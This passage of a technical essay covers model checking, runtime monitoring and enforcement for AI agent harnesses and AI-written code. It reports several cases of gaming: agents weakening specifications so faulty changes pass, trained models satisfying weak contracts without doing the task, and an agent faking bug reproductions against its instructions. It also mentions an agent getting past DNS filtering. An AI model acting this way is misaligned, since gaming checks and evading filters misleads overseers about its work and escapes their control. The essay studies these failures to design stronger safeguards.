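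*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) adds a check of the generated formula. A language model turns driving directions into LTL, and a tool then tests whether every trace that satisfies the formula also satisfies a given safety restriction, a property called language inclusion. The test compares two formulas and involves no program. If inclusion fails, a second language model explains the counterexample and the first revises the formula, for up to 25 rounds.

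Only one of 50 formulas complied with the restriction at first. Li and colleagues report a violation rate of 0 percent after the revisions, as expected from a system that outputs a formula only if it passes the check. That rate covers only the 36 cases that produced an output. In the others, the tools failed, the system ran out of revision rounds, or no formula for the directions could comply with the restriction.

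The result also doesn't show that the restriction was sensible. The experiment used only one restriction, of the form G(…) → G(straight_1km ∧ arrive_destination), where the first part is a condition on the car's turns. As printed, the formula requires a car that always meets this condition to be at its destination from the start.

Nor does a 0 percent violation rate mean that the formulas still express the directions. Li and colleagues judged 88 percent of the outputs consistent with them. In their own worked example, the directions begin with driving straight for 200 metres, but the final formula has only this in its place:

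F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m

The formula means that the car will either drive straight for 200 metres at some point or never do so, which is true of every trace. It passed even though it no longer expressed the instruction. A self-contradictory formula would also pass, because no trace satisfies it and therefore none can break the restriction.

### Weakening the specification until the change passes

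If a coding agent writes both the code and the specification, it can get a faulty change through the gate by changing the specification. For example, the retry violates the invariant G(exec → fresh) because *fresh* becomes false when the first launch ends. If the agent edits the system model so that *fresh* becomes false only when the harness returns to idle, the retry passes even though the invariant is unchanged.

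Training can encourage such shortcuts. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model earned rewards for code that satisfied function contracts in the proof language Dafny. Some contracts required less than the intended task, and the language model wrote code that satisfied them without doing the task. One specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, so the language model called that function. In each case, the verifier correctly accepted the code because it satisfied the contract.

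*SpecRL* (2026) describes training in which the language model writes the contracts itself. A postcondition that is always true is easy to verify, so it could score higher than a serious attempt that fails. The training therefore gives no reward for such empty contracts, for added assumptions, or for changes to the original code.

Telling the agent not to cheat isn't enough. When Cheng and colleagues ran Specula with Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the replay step. For six of them, the agent "reproduced" the bug by injecting an illegal state into the running program, which its instructions prohibited. Opus 4.8 did not do this under the same instructions.

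A team can keep the specification where the author of a change cannot edit it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) applies this idea to the automatic checks that score coding agents. Its method copies only the agent's expected outputs into a new sandbox and evaluates them there, so the agent cannot tamper with the checker's files. Similarly, a gate could take the source code from the proposed change and everything else from a protected repository. The protected files should include the definitions of *exec*, *appr* and *fresh* as well as the formulas. A hand-written system model is harder to protect, because it has to change with the code.

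Protecting properties from changes also preserves any mistakes in them. For a part of the network operating system SONiC, Specula's agent first wrote an invariant that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. The model checker found four counterexamples, one after another, that were legitimate behavior, such as a moment during the handover from one gateway to the other, so freezing the first version would have blocked correct code.

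So a person should approve any change to a property. There may be few enough properties for this to be practical. *Lamport Agent* describes an earlier tool that produced eight invariants for DeepSeek's distributed file system, 3FS. But Cheng and colleagues consider human review of generated specifications expensive and unreliable. A reviewer could easily accept the formula ¬exec W appr as an approval rule without noticing that it covers only the first execution.

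A language-inclusion check could make the review easier. If the old property allows every trace that the new one allows, the change hasn't weakened the property. Otherwise, the tool returns a trace that only the new property allows. If someone replaced the full approval rule with ¬exec W appr, the tool could return the trace with two launches after one approval. The reviewer would then only have to decide whether the harness should be allowed to launch twice after one approval. This comparison can't detect a change in what *exec* or *appr* means.

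The team can detect such changes by keeping a few deliberately broken harnesses, with faults such as the retry and a launch straight from the pending state, and requiring the check to fail on each. This would catch the edit to *fresh*, because the broken harness with the retry would then pass. The method is probably the strongest of the four safeguards, since it tests the properties, definitions and system model together. Some of the broken harnesses can be based on old bugs. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-written system models could reproduce known bugs in five systems. But a check that catches these faults may still miss other kinds, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found with their repaired checks. The team should therefore hide some broken harnesses from the coding agent and add new ones over time.

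Specula requires evidence for each invariant, which lets a reviewer see where a rule came from. This gives only limited protection against errors, because an invariant inferred from wrong code may be wrong in the same way. 87 percent of Specula's invariants cited the code or its comments, while only 20 percent cited documentation or reference literature (an invariant could cite several sources).

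Evidence for weakening a property should predate the proposed change or come from someone other than the change's author. Otherwise, a developer could add the retry with a comment saying that one approval covers every attempt, and the agent could cite that comment as a reason to weaken the approval rule. MongoDB's weaker invariant also rested on a change recorded in the project's history, and that change reflected a real design decision. Someone responsible for the harness's permissions has to say whether the retry comment also reflects one.

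## What does model checking catch that runtime monitoring misses, and the reverse?

A team can also check an agreed property after release with a runtime monitor, which reads the events of a real execution and reports any violation. A model checker covers every run of a simplified system model before release, whereas a monitor covers one run of the actual program as it happens. The model checker can therefore find the retry before any command has hung, if the system model includes it. A monitor needs no system model, so it also catches violations by code that the model omits, but only when they occur.

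*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) describes model checking as deciding whether every trace a program can produce satisfies a property, and monitoring as deciding whether a single trace does. Monitoring usually takes far less computation and avoids state explosion. It can also treat the program as a black box, as long as the program emits the events that the property mentions.

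A runtime monitor checks only the behavior that occurs while it is running. If one command in ten thousand hangs and times out, a trial of 1,000 commands has a 90 percent chance of including no timeouts (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90), which would leave the monitor with nothing to report. Faults that depend on timing are also easy to miss. For example, a monitor could have reported the old deadlock that Specula found in libgomp only in a run where the threads finished in the wrong order.

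### Three verdicts

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but at any moment a monitor has read only a finite opening part. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| True | Every continuation of the trace so far satisfies the formula |
| False | No continuation satisfies it |
| Not yet known | Some continuations satisfy it and others don't |

"Every continuation" includes those that the program could never produce, because the monitor has no system model to exclude them.

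The rule ¬act W log, which requires a log entry before the first action, can receive any of the three verdicts. The verdict is "not yet known" until an action or a log entry occurs. If an action comes first, the verdict becomes false. If a log entry comes first, it becomes true and the monitor can stop. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading because it could not distinguish a settled rule from one the program may still break.

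To build such a monitor, they translate both the formula and its negation into Büchi automata and mark the states from which some infinite continuation leads to acceptance. As events arrive, the monitor tracks which states each automaton could be in. If none of the possible states in the formula's automaton is marked, the verdict is false. If none in the negation's automaton is marked, the verdict is true. The monitor therefore reaches each verdict at the earliest event that settles it. A complete table of the monitor's states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so their software computes entries only as it needs them.

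A monitor may never be able to reach a verdict on some formulas. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an "ugly prefix" if no further events can lead to a verdict of true or false, and they call a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are some others. One of these others is the rule that an agent either stays in read-only mode forever, or works in read-only or draft mode until the user signs off. A sign-off makes the verdict true, and entering any other mode before the sign-off makes it false. But an agent that stays in draft mode forever breaks the rule without the monitor ever reporting it.

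For a monitorable property, a verdict always remains possible but may never come. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, reports that deciding whether an LTL formula is monitorable is PSPACE-hard, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the formula's length. An engineer can usually check monitorability by hand for rules as short as the ones here.

### The two rules at run time

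The three-state monitor that the model checker used for the approval rule can also run in production. Its verdict is "false" in the "violated" state and "not yet known" in the other two. In the changed harness, the verdict stays "not yet known" through idle, pending, approved and running. It becomes "false" at the second "running", when the command has already restarted and may be deleting the rest of the files. If no command ever times out, the monitor never reports the fault.

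In the original harness, the monitor's verdict never becomes true, because the events observed so far cannot rule out that the next two will both be launches. After a year of clean logs, the verdict is still "not yet known". The model checker settled the same question after examining four combined states.

The monitor also needs the harness to log each launch as a separate event. If the monitor only read the harness's state once a second, one long command would look the same as a command and its retry.

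The monitor can never decide the return-to-idle rule, G(pending → F idle). The rule is a liveness property, so no finite trace can show a violation, and none can show that the rule holds, because a later request might get stuck. Every finite trace is therefore an ugly prefix. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a later version of the semantics that splits the unknown verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". A monitor using this version would report "presumably false" during the endless retry, but also during every ordinary command that is still running. A deadline such as "within ten steps" is more useful, because the monitor can report a violation as soon as the limit passes.

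### Blocking the action before it happens

A monitor can prevent the second launch if the harness needs its approval first. The monitor adds the proposed launch to the trace so far, finds that the verdict would be false, and blocks the launch. This is called runtime enforcement.

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) builds on two earlier works about what enforcement can achieve. In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties. Its decision to halt must be based on what has already happened and what is about to happen. If a rule isn't a safety property, some traces that violate it look acceptable at every step, so the monitor never has grounds to halt them. In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described edit automata, which can also drop an action and let the program continue,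 or insert an action of their own.

An edit automaton could handle the retry better than a halt by holding back the second launch, showing the user a new request, and releasing the launch if the user agrees. It can insert the request but not the approval, which has to come from a person. Halting also can't enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that requires an answer within ten minutes, because stopping the harness doesn't produce an answer.

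Enforcement also works only for actions that pass through the monitor. If a developer adds a new way to launch commands and forgets to call the monitor there, the rule isn't enforced on those launches. A model checker can look for such a path before release by checking that the monitor always permits a command before it launches.

### Temporal rules for agents' tool calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. Engineers write the rules in a small language rather than in LTL. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires one call followed by another. *Forall* restricts every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one call of a certain kind. Rules can also refer to stored data through read-only functions. For example, a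 rule can allow a shop's agent to look up an order only if it has already identified the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer.

When the language model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the recorded trace and translates the trace and rules into a first-order logic formula. A solver then checks whether the call complies. If it doesn't, Agent-C has the language model generate another. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it gives the language model an error message that lists possible reasons.

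Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for a shop and an airline. Conformance measures how well the agents followed the tool-use rules, and utility is the share of tasks they completed without breaking a rule.

| Language model | Set-up | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No guardrails | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
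| GPT-5 | No guardrails | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account after paying by credit card. The system prompt prohibited this, but Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund when it had no guardrails. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person. Weaker language models gained more, with open-weight models averaging 37.8 percent conformance without guardrails and 100 percent with Agent-C.

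We expect perfect conformance from a system that refuses every call that breaks its rules. The increase in utility is more informative, because an agent that refused everything would score badly on it. However, the measure gives no credit for tasks the agent completed by breaking a rule, which favours enforcement. Both language models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without enforcement.

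Agent-C's guarantee is weaker for *After* rules. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and the language model ends the session with a file still open. Agent-C marks the session as ending in an error, but it doesn't close the file.

The extra computation a rejected call requires depends on the language model. If the model has open weights, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and regenerate only that call. Commercial providers don't give Agent-C the access it needs to do this, so it has to resubmit the whole prompt.

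*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) takes a simpler approach, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. The language has no temporal operators, so a rule about the order of events needs a condition, written in ordinary code, that searches the agent's history. The approval rule would become "before a launch, if *fresh* is false, ask the user", which enforces the invariant G(exec → fresh).

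Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec with three kinds of agent. One was a coding agent that was told to do risky things, such as posting sensitive files online. It tried to run 422 programs, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them. Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of over 90 percent, which matches their table (333 of 364) if we leave out two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested fault. They inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

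With AgentSpec, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, whereas without it the robot had carried out 79 percent of those that risked breaking things. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent with AgentSpec. A self-driving system using AgentSpec obeyed the law in every run of eight traffic scenarios. Wang and colleagues wrote the coding agent's rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so that agent's results don't show how well such rules handle unforeseen risks. They report that AgentSpec adds milliseconds of overhead.

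Kamath and colleagues also ran AgentSpec on τ-bench, where it brought the open-weight models to 82.3 percent conformance. They attribute part of the gap to AgentSpec's lack of access to the data behind the tools, though they developed a competing system. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has since reused Agent-C's checker for agents whose programs a language model writes and revises.

After a timeout, the harness launches the command again without consulting the language model. Agent-C and AgentSpec might not stop this retry, because both check an action when the model proposes it. If the retry is inside the code that runs the tool, Agent-C's trace records one call for two executions. Writing the approval rule with Agent-C's *Before* would leave another gap, because *Before* requires only one earlier approval, however many launches follow. To enforce the rule, the team would have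 to put a check that reads *fresh* in the launch function itself.

### LTL monitors in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has monitors that check real-time threads, which must respond within a strict time limit, against rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linear temporal logic*, engineers originally had to draw each monitor as an automaton, which was complicated and error-prone for some rules. They can now write an LTL formula in English words, and a tool called rvgen generates a Büchi automaton in C from it. The monitor reads events from tracepoints, places where the kernel can report what it is doing.

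Linux kernel documentation's *Real-time application monitors* lists three monitors. The simplest has the rule `always (RT imply not PAGEFAULT)`, or G(RT → ¬PAGEFAULT). A page fault occurs when a program uses memory that the kernel hasn't made ready, and preparing the memory can delay an urgent task. Another monitor checks how real-time threads go to sleep and wake up. Part of its rule has almost the same form as the approval rule:

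(¬SCHEDULE_IN) U RT_FRIENDLY_WAKE

After falling asleep, the thread must not run again until something suitable has woken it, such as a thread of equal or higher priority. The strong until (U) also requires that such a wake-up eventually comes, but a monitor can never report a violation of that requirement. The third monitor reports the same kind of fault by checking the thread that does the waking.

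According to the documentation, the page-fault monitor can miss faults because the memory a thread needs may happen to be ready during a test, and developers can make page faults more likely by filling up the computer's memory. A model checker would explore the cases with and without a fault, but it would need a model of the kernel's memory management. Developers also have to judge whether a warning indicates a real problem, since some applications sleep in unsafe ways on purpose.

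A monitor's rules can become outdated as the code changes, just as a system model can. Cao (2026), the kernel developer who wrote the sleep monitor, describes the continuing work of keeping it accurate in messages attached to the code. In April 2026, he added a way of sleeping to the permitted list because a change elsewhere in the kernel had made it safe.

In July, he stopped monitoring the kernel's own threads. Some of their legitimate wake-ups looked like violations, and distinguishing them from real violations required a kernel setting that added overhead even with the monitor off. Most of these threads had also started before the monitor, so it lacked information about their state. Similarly, an approval monitor that started in the middle of a session could flag an approved launch as a violation because it had not recorded the approval.

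Cao also changed where the sleep monitor reports a violation, because the original report showed the code that woke the thread but not what the thread had been doing. Developers have this problem less often with a model checker, because its counterexample contains every step from the start.

These monitors show that LTL can be practical in a large, fast-changing program, but the documentation gives no count of the faults they have found. Cao worried that the overhead would discourage Linux distributions from including the sleep monitor, so developers may be its main users so far.

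### When an assumption about the environment is false

Every proof about a harness assumes something about its surroundings, such as that the sandbox confines the commands or that a network filter works. If an assumption is false, the check can pass while the real system breaks the rule. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past the DNS filtering that restricted its internet access.

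Suppose a team had used a model checker on the software around such an agent. Let *outside* mean that the agent communicates with a server that isn't on the permitted list, so the rule is G ¬outside. The system model lets the agent request anything, but it sends every request through a filter that rejects unlisted servers. No move leads to a state in which *outside* is true, so the model checker finds no violation. It would give the same result after the incident, because nothing in the system model would have changed. What the team has proved is

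G filter_works → G ¬outside

Once the filter fails, the left side of the implication is false, so the whole formula is true whatever the agent does. The proof is still correct, but the team can no longer conclude anything from it about the agent's access to the internet. Treating the language model as a source of arbitrary outputs doesn't fix this, because that covers every request the agent could make but not every mistake the filter could make.

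The team could also let the filter accept or reject each request arbitrarily. The rule would then fail, which would show that the filter is the only barrier. If the sandbox had another barrier, such as having no network connection, the rule would still hold. A team can remove assumptions one at a time to find out before release which ones the result depends on.

A monitor that reads network traffic directly would report the first connection to an unlisted server, even if nobody had foreseen how the filter might fail. It would need a source of information independent of the filter, because a request that the filter had wrongly accepted would look permitted in the filter's log.

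### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

The two methods can be combined by proving a property under stated assumptions before release and monitoring those assumptions afterwards. For the agent harness, this might look as follows:

| Assumption | How to test it at run time |
|---|---|
| No command can alter the harness | Compare the harness's files with the approved version before each launch |
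| Every launch goes through the launch function | Compare the operating system's record of new processes with the harness's log |
| The filter blocks unlisted servers | Check the network traffic outside the sandbox |
| Every command eventually ends | Impossible; monitor a deadline instead |

If a test fails, the harness should stop launching commands, because the proof no longer applies. Such a test can give an earlier warning than monitoring the property itself. For example, a test would detect a changed harness file before the altered harness had launched anything without approval.

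The last assumption is a fairness assumption, the kind that removed the endless retry from the model checker's results. It is written GF ¬exec, which has the same form as GF p, Bauer and colleagues' example of a formula that no monitor can decide. A team whose proof relies on fairness therefore can't test that assumption at run time.

Hu and colleagues go further and argue that safety should rest on the run-time check. They consider a language model that may be malicious or compromised and regularly writes new device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. A proof would have to cover every new version, and it would hold only if the hardware description is accurate, the compiler is trustworthy and the running program is the one that was verified. If any of these conditions fails, the driver can do irreversible damage without warning.

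In their design, the driver only proposes commands. A fixed program called the mediator holds the specification and is the only program that can send commands to the device. The exchange has four steps:

1. The mediator gives the driver a pending request, together with a token that the driver can't forge.
2. The driver proposes a command and returns the token.
3. The mediator checks that the token is current and unused, that the command matches the original request, and that any free choices are within the permitted range.
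4. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command and records the actual outcome. Otherwise it rejects the proposal, and nothing reaches the device.

In an example from Hu and colleagues, the request is to write to disk block 100, but the driver proposes block 200. Block 200 is a valid address and the data comes from the right place, so a permissions check alone would accept the command. The mediator compares the command with the request, so it rejects the mismatch. It also rejects a correct command proposed a second time, because it accepts each token only once.

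The same design would close two gaps in the agent harness. If each approval produced a single-use token, the retry would fail because it had no new token, so the token would serve the same purpose as *fresh*. The mediator would also hold the text of the approved command, so it would detect an attempt by the harness to run a different one.

Hu and colleagues list six conditions that such a mediator needs. The last column applies them to a harness that launches shell commands.

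| Condition | Meaning | In the agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each effect shows which operation it belongs to | A launch is recognisable, but what the command will do is not |
| Observable inputs | The mediator can read everything the rule depends on | Yes, if it holds the approvals |
| Correlatability | It can group effects by operation and recover their order | Yes, if each launch carries a token |
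| Completeness | No effect can bypass it | Only if the sandbox prevents other launches |
| Enumerable outcomes | It has a full list of possible results | Yes, such as success, error and timeout |
| Explicit durability | Saving something permanently is a separate, visible step | The record of used tokens has to survive a crash |

The design suits a rule about launches better than a rule about what a shell command does. Storing the token's status durably matters because a harness that crashed just after a launch might otherwise restart with the token still marked as unused.

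The position paper has no implementation or measurements, so nobody yet knows how much the mediator would slow a driver down or how large it would become. The mediator's advantage is that a new version of the driver needs no new proof. Hu and colleagues don't claim that it would involve less trusted code than a proof. Their guarantee would cover only safety properties, because a driver could still do nothing at all. The mediator would also enforce any mistake in the specification.

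Model checking is still useful in such a design. The mediator is a small, fixed program, so it is a good candidate for a proof, and any change to it should go through the deployment gate. Checking the harness before release can also prevent failures that the mediator would only contain. The mediator would block each retried launch, so users would be safe but would get an error whenever a command timed out. If the team had used the model checker to search for a trace in which a retry succeeds without a new approval, they would have found none, and the developer would have learned before release that the feature could not work.

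## What has been found when AI-written code was checked?

Few researchers have checked AI-written programs against LTL formulas. Most studies of such programs have looked for crashes, invalid memory access and broken function contracts, partly because tools can find these without a rule about the order of events. The published work closest to the approval rule concerns robots.

### Robot programs checked against LTL

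In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024), Yang, Ward and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, write programs for robots. They checked the programs against LTL safety properties with NuSMV, the predecessor of nuXmv. The programs call functions that report what the robot senses, such as a pedestrian ahead, and functions that make it act, such as by driving or stopping. The robot's designer assigns an atomic proposition to each function beforehand, so the language model cannot misinterpret the propositions.

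The tool uses fixed rules to build a new system model from each program, turning branches, loops and function calls into states of an automaton. It assumes that any combination of sensor readings can follow any other, so a pedestrian can appear at any step. This is similar to assuming that a language model can output anything.

One task was to turn right at an intersection under the rule

G(pedestrian → X ¬drive)

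The first program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. NuSMV returned a trace in which another pedestrian arrived after the stop. A second program, generated from the same prompt, passed. In another task, a robot had to fetch a backpack, with the invariant that it could ask for help only when both a person and the backpack were present. One program broke this invariant in a case that a tester could easily overlook. If somebody took the backpack and answered "no", the robot asked the next person to load a backpack that was gone.

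### Combining verified programs

A robot often runs several programs in a row. Ten programs can form 1,000 sequences of three, so Yang and colleagues wanted to check each program once instead of checking every sequence. Under their theorem, the programs satisfy a safety property in any order if each program satisfies it by itself and the step from one program to the next never turns an acceptable trace into a bad prefix.

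As stated, the theorem is false for some rules that depend on earlier events. One such rule is that an agent must send no email after reading a secret, G(read → G ¬send). Suppose one program reads a secret file and then idles, and another idles and then sends an email. Each program satisfies the rule alone, and the step between them doesn't break it because the agent neither reads nor sends then. But running the first program and then the second breaks the rule. The error in the proof is that it relies on the second program's own check, which started with no earlier events.

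The theorem does hold if every violation is visible in a single state or in two neighbouring states, as is true of all seven rules in the experiments. Checking the approval rule requires more of the history than that, but a team can safely combine programs that satisfy it because each program must obtain its own approval before it first runs. For the email rule, the team would have to recheck the second program, assuming that an earlier one had read a secret. Any deployment gate that reuses old results for parts of a program needs the same care.

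### Training on programs that pass

Yang and colleagues also used the model checker to select training data, so nobody had to label the examples by hand. They generated several programs for each driving task, kept those that satisfied all the rules, and trained GPT-4o-mini further on 100 pairs of task and program.

The training raised the probability of satisfying the rules on new driving tasks by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. Putting one worked example in the prompt had the same effect without training. The training also improved results with other robots and rules by an average of 30 percent.

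These figures count satisfied rules, not completed tasks. A program that never drives and never stops satisfies all three driving rules vacuously, so the filter would keep it as training data for the language model. A team that copied this method would also need to require that each program complete its task. The results show how often one small model from 2024 wrote compliant programs, but they don't measure how often the checker was wrong.

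### Industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller is an industrial computer that runs machinery. It repeats one program, each time reading the sensors, then calculating and setting the outputs. Each repetition is called a scan, which is a natural unit of time for LTL. For example, G(alarm → X ¬motor) means that whenever the alarm is on in one scan, the motor is off in the next.

Two systems from 2024 applied model checking to AI-written controller code. LLM4PLC ran each program through a grammar checker, a compiler and the model checker nuXmv, and used the errors to guide the next attempt. According to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), this raised the share of programs that passed from 47 to 72 percent. The pipeline also included better prompts and further training of the language model, so the increase can't be attributed to the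 model checker alone. Agents4PLC divided the work among several agents and checked the results with PLCverif, a tool that translates controller programs and common requirement patterns into input for model checkers. Agents4PLC also supplied a benchmark of 117 tasks.

Later work casts doubt on that benchmark. Engineers who audited its 117 tasks for *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found defects in the oracle, the material used to decide whether an answer is right, for 43 of them. Some contained wrong constants or contradictory requirements. Even a perfect model checker could therefore have accepted a wrong program or rejected a right one on more than a third of the tasks.

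Tu and colleagues corrected the tasks and used them to test their own system, SemaPLC. A program passed if the model checker could confirm at least 80 percent of its properties, with timeouts counted as failures. SemaPLC averaged 72.6 percent across seven language models, compared with 63.9 percent for the best earlier system. The threshold is reasonable for comparing systems but far too low for deciding whether to deploy a program, because a program could break one safety rule in five and still pass. The score also combines all the properties of a task, so it doesn't show how often the programs broke rules about the order of events.

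A second test put the generated code into existing projects and compared its outputs with those of a reference program. SemaPLC averaged only 52.2 out of 100, though the best earlier system scored 31.4. Code can evidently satisfy most of its formal properties in isolation and still behave wrongly when connected to other code.

SemaPLC uses the model checker only for grading. While writing a program, the agent must get it through a review against the requirements, compilation, and tests on a running controller. The way the harness handles these results would be useful in a deployment gate. Any edit cancels all earlier results, so nobody has to trust the agent's opinion that a small edit was harmless. The harness also checks the agent's claims against the harness's log of tool calls and confirms that the delivered file is identical to the one that last compiled. The agent can repair the code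 after a failed check, at most twice per check.

Other recent work on controllers also relies on running the code. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) evaluates generated programs scan by scan, and *PLCWorld* (2026) tests them in simulated plants. In *Trace2ST* (2026), Claude agents reconstruct controller programs from recorded inputs and outputs. Simulation can reveal mismatches between a program and its plant that a check of isolated properties would miss, but it covers only the simulated situations.

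### Assertions and memory safety

There is more evidence on faults such as reading outside an array. An early example is FormAI, a dataset of 112,000 C programs written by GPT-3.5, which Norbert Tihanyi and colleagues published in 2023. ESBMC, a bounded model checker, found vulnerabilities in just over half of the programs. They were small, separate programs, and GPT-3.5 is now long out of date, so the figure is no guide to current coding agents.

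Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, checked larger and more recent code. Their tool, BMC-Agent, combines language models with CBMC for programs in C and Kani for programs in Rust. It checks function contracts and assertions, not LTL formulas, in four steps:

1. Infer a contract. A language model reads a function and the code that calls it, then writes a precondition and a postcondition in a small formal language.
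2. Check the function. The bounded model checker examines it in isolation, using contracts in place of the functions it calls.
3. Validate the counterexample. The tool tests whether real callers could supply the inputs and whether the problem remains with the real code of the called functions. Where possible, it also compiles and runs the counterexample. A language model then judges whether the situation could arise in practice.
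4. Refine. If the counterexample is unrealistic, a language model proposes a better contract or different settings, and the check runs again. An automatic guard rejects contracts that would exclude inputs from real callers.

One of the programs was VibeOS, a hobby operating system of about 15,000 lines that its developer wrote with a lot of help from AI. Its function for copying an image to the screen multiplies the image's width by its height without checking the result. CBMC found that with a width of about 2.4 billion and a height of 16, the product is too large for a 32-bit number and wraps around to 2,560. When the tool ran this counterexample, the program crashed.

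BMC-Agent reported 43 candidate bugs in 600 VibeOS functions, and the researchers confirmed 21 of them. They estimated the cost at about $0.15 per function, or $90 in total, by extrapolating from 42.8 percent of the calls to language models.

A function that passes may still be faulty, partly because the tool follows loops for only four iterations by default. Sun and colleagues regard contracts that are too weak as the main danger, because they produce no counterexample or other sign that anything is missing. In the third step, the language model can also dismiss a real bug. According to an earlier version of the paper, the tool treated a counterexample as unrealistic when the language model couldn't decide. This reduces false alarms, but it is the wrong default for the approval rule.

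### FM-Agent and the missing ordering bugs

The researchers compared BMC-Agent with FM-Agent (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026), which uses a language model for the check itself. The model writes each function's contract in ordinary English, then works through the function a few statements at a time, deducing what must be true after each group. If its conclusion doesn't match the contract, FM-Agent generates up to ten tests to try to trigger the suspected bug.

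The method depends on language models predicting what code does. In a trial on small Rust functions, Claude Code predicted the output correctly for 438 of 444 random inputs. That is accurate enough to find many bugs but not to prove code correct, because a proof has to cover every input. Ding and colleagues report that FM-Agent found 522 new bugs across several AI-written systems of 11,000 to 143,000 lines, which their developers had already tested. It took at most two days per system.

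On VibeOS, the two tools found different kinds of bug:

| | BMC-Agent | FM-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Formal | Ordinary English |
| Method of checking | Bounded model checker | Language model |
| Candidate bugs | 43 | 120 |
| Confirmed bugs | 21 (49%) | 20 (17%) |
| Confirmed API-contract or ordering bugs | 0 | 6 |

An API-contract bug is a misuse of another component's functions, such as calling them without meeting a required condition. BMC-Agent was much better at avoiding false alarms, though its own developers ran the comparison. But it confirmed none of the bugs most similar to violations of the approval rule.

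This result is unsurprising because BMC-Agent checks one function at a time, and a typical contract describes only the function's inputs and results, so the unapproved retry would pass. Contracts in English can more easily include a condition such as "the user has approved this execution", and a language model can look for code that ignores it. However, the model doesn't search all the traces, so it may miss such code.

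The limitation lies mainly in the inferred contracts, since CBMC can find the retry once an engineer has added the assertion about *fresh*. The approach can help find bugs in the order of operations in other code. The same paper reports 14 fixes that Linux driver maintainers accepted, and several of them address such bugs. Some drivers, for example, switched off clocks after an attempt to suspend the device had failed.

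The comparison is small, and its last category doesn't separate ordering bugs from other misuse of functions. It still gives a team good reason not to treat a clean result from automatically inferred contracts as evidence that the approval rule holds. The team should write its important temporal rules separately. An English contract from a tool like FM-Agent could suggest a rule nobody had thought of, which an engineer could then turn into a formula.

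When code changes, FM-Agent rechecks new and modified functions, functions whose contracts have changed, and functions that call one whose contract has changed. It also uses the commit message or the original prompt to look for code that the developer should have changed but didn't. For the retry, this might lead it to the approval code, which the developer never touched. A gate that selected properties based only on the edited lines could miss that connection.

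### Claude's C Compiler

Both tools also examined Claude's C Compiler, which Claude wrote in Rust. One of its functions decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it immediately rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters, so it wrongly rejects the keyword `nullptr`.

When a language model wrote the contract from this function alone, it copied the mistake, describing the 16 characters as a requirement. When it also considered what the calling code expected, the contract covered all the standard keywords, which exposed the bug. A four-line C program could trigger the bug. A gate that derives its rules only from the code under review can likewise copy that code's mistakes into its rules.

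The number of bugs that BMC-Agent found in the compiler depends on what counts as a bug. The earlier version of the paper reported 25, of which 24 could crash the program, mostly in small functions that read or write data without checking its position or size. But the researchers acknowledged that every existing caller made the necessary checks first, so no current path through the compiler led to a crash. They counted these faults because an outside program could call the functions directly. They also argued that a specially crafted input file could reach the faults, which is hard to reconcile with their statement about the callers.

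The current version lists seven confirmed defects in the compiler, based on Kani's counterexamples and a manual review of the source. The stricter figure is better to cite. Latent faults, which existing checks keep unreachable, still matter because a coding agent might later add a caller that omits the check. It is sensible for a gate to record these faults and block a change only when it makes one reachable.

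The remaining bug in the earlier count was in a function that should round a number up to a multiple of another. When the calculation would overflow, the function returned the original number instead. For example, when asked to round the largest possible number up to a multiple of eight, it returned a number that leaves a remainder of seven when divided by eight. The function didn't crash, so the bug was found only by checking its result against a postcondition that required a correct multiple. Kani also confirmed, for inputs up to a fixed length, that two of the compiler's hash functions calculate what their contracts require.

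### A large change without a model checker

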